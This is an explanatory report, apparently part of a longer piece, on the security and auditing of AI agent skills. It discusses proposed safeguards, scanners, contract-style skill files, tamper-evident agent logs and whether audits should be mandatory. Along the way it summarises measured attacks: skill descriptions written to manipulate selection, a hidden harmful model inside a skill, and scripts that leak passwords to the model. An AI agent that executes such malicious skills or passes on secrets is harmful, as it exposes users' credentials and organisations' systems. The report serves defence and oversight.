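OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, has published one for skills, called the Agentic Skills Top 10. The list dates from March 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and one entry covers skills that spread through a company without oversight. Following the list is voluntary, but OpenClaw uses it as a guide when it assesses skills on ClawHub.

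None of the provisions described here requires an independent audit of a skill before its release. They put most of the responsibility on whoever builds the skill into a product or uses it at work.

### Proposals and how far researchers have tested them

Li proposes eight safeguards for any system where people or agents create and share skills. The assignments in the second column are suggestions based on what each party can see and control.

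| Safeguard | Who could best provide it | Evidence that Li cites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A scan before a registry accepts the skill | Registry | Tested: one scanner costs about $0.006 per skill |
| Monitoring for descriptions written to manipulate search or selection | Registry | Attacks measured |
| A list of dependencies, permissions, bundled models and network addresses | Author | Attacks measured: a harmful model hidden in a skill succeeded over 97% of the time |
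| A check on whether to use the skill for this particular request | Agent supplier | Tested: better at recognising risky uses than a scan of the files alone |
| Limits on files, networks and program output | Agent supplier and organisation | Need measured: 520 of 17,022 skills leaked passwords or keys |
| A log of every change to the skill | Whoever maintains it | A design, without strong test results |
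| A release decision that takes the field into account | Organisation | Tested on 75 medical skills |
| Rules for ownership, removal, repair and disclosure | Registry | Theft of skills and poor disclosure measured |

A scan alone is not enough. In the study of leaked passwords, researchers could find 76.3% of the problems only by reading the instructions and code together. Many leaks came from scripts that printed a password while reporting their progress, and the harness passed the printed text to the model. A scanner that reads scripts and instructions separately can miss these leaks, but a harness can stop them by removing passwords from the output.

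SkillSieve, the cheap scanner in the table, missed nearly half of the harmful skills in the comparison by Gandhi and colleagues. It is useful for a first pass, but a company should not treat its approval as an audit. Li also notes that researchers have produced many attacks and partial defences but few complete systems that protect a skill from creation to use. As a result, nobody has shown how well all eight safeguards work together or what they would cost.

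Liu's contract-style skills would change what a skill's author writes. Besides the permissions and human approval sections mentioned earlier, each SKILL.md file states its inputs, the evidence it requires, the final checks and when to hand work to a person. In May 2026, Liu tested this with eight models on 15 invented office tasks, using other models as judges. The contract version beat both a very short skill and no skill on every model. Compared with an ordinary skill containing similar information, it scored slightly higher on six models and slightly lower on two. Most of the benefit to an agent's work therefore seems to come from the information, with the headings adding little.

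In a second experiment, Liu rewrote eight public skills as contracts, and the share of answers with a critical error fell from 8.3% to 1.3%. Liu did not test ordinary skills with the same added information, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the format. Neither experiment measured whether the headings also help human reviewers, which Liu intends them to do.

*Auditable Agents* deals with what happens after an agent has acted. In that paper, published in April, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out five requirements for an agent's records:

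- They must show what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- They must include the context, such as failed attempts and human approvals.
- They must contain the information needed to decide whether the agent broke a rule.
- They must trace responsibility from the user through the agent and the skill to any outside service.
- They must reveal tampering.

Suppose the finance department has a rule that an agent may email an expense report only after the employee approves it. If the log records every email but no approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether a given email broke the rule, and more email entries would not help. Nian and colleagues call such a rule "undecidable" from the record, which is different from finding that the agent complied.

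The paper tests parts of this proposal. Software that checked each action before it ran and wrote a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. Other experiments recovered some information about who was responsible when the usual logs were missing. These results suggest that keeping such records is feasible, but they do not show that companies that keep them resolve incidents faster or more fairly. The paper also proposes an "Auditability Card", a short report on how well an agent system meets the five requirements.

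A fourth proposal, *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), lets a system update its skills only when a recorded run contains a successful discovery that is reusable in other tasks. The system first decides whether the skill, the agent's own efforts or the environment caused the result. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, the method raised GPT-5.2's score from 51.1% to 53.7% and GPT-5.5's from 79.8% to 80.7%, but on the 30 hardest tasks both models did worse than they had without skills. The experiment measured usefulness, so it does not show that the same rule would keep out a malicious change.

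These proposals are compatible because they apply at different times. Contracts help a reviewer before release, Li's safeguards cover the whole life of a skill, and records help establish what went wrong after an incident. The scans have the most evidence behind them and the parts that assign responsibility after an incident have the least, although a company may need those parts most when an author, a registry and an agent supplier blame one another.

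### Whether audits should be mandatory

The best argument for mandatory audits is that many users cannot inspect a skill themselves. An accountant who installs one may not be able to read its script, and has no way to negotiate with an anonymous author. If audits are voluntary, careful authors will get them and attackers will not, but this does little to help users who don't know what a missing audit means.

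The main argument on the other side is cost, which depends on the kind of audit. Scanning all 1.55 million skills listed on skills.sh once, at $0.006 each, would cost about $9,300, which a registry could pay without charging authors. A more accurate scanner would cost more. At the speed of NVIDIA's live trials, running the roughly 56 paired tasks needed to confirm a typical helpful skill's benefit would take about eight hours in one configuration, and somebody has to write the tasks. If registries required live trials from every author, many people who share small skills for free would stop, or would publish them only on their own sites.

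A mandatory audit can also make users less careful, because they can easily mistake a badge for a guarantee. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes an "OpenAI Verified" badge for plugins that OpenAI has reviewed for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI adds that the badge does not replace an organisation's own review of privacy, security and suppliers, but someone who sees only "Verified" will not know that. A badge that showed what the auditor checked, in which version and on what date would be less likely to mislead.

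Requiring every skill to pass a registry's audit would give the registry's operator a lot of power over authors. A false alarm could remove a competitor's skill or cut off somebody's income. On some registries, banning an author hides all of that author's skills, including the harmless ones. On ClawHub, OpenClaw can already send an automatic warning to an account whose behaviour suggests serious abuse, and later act against the account automatically if the signals continue. Automation helps against attackers who open many accounts, but it makes a prompt appeal to a human more important. A strict registry may also drive some risky skills to places with no audit, since most harnesses accept skills from any web address.

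The amount of auditing required should therefore depend on how much harm a skill could do. Public registries have good reason to scan every version and block confirmed malware, as long as authors can see the evidence and appeal. It makes sense to require a full audit for skills that handle money, health data or other people's accounts, or that hundreds of employees will use. The organisation that deploys the skill is best placed to require this audit, because it can test its own configuration and will bear much of the loss. For a small text-only skill that its author shares with a few friends, a scan and an honest description are enough.
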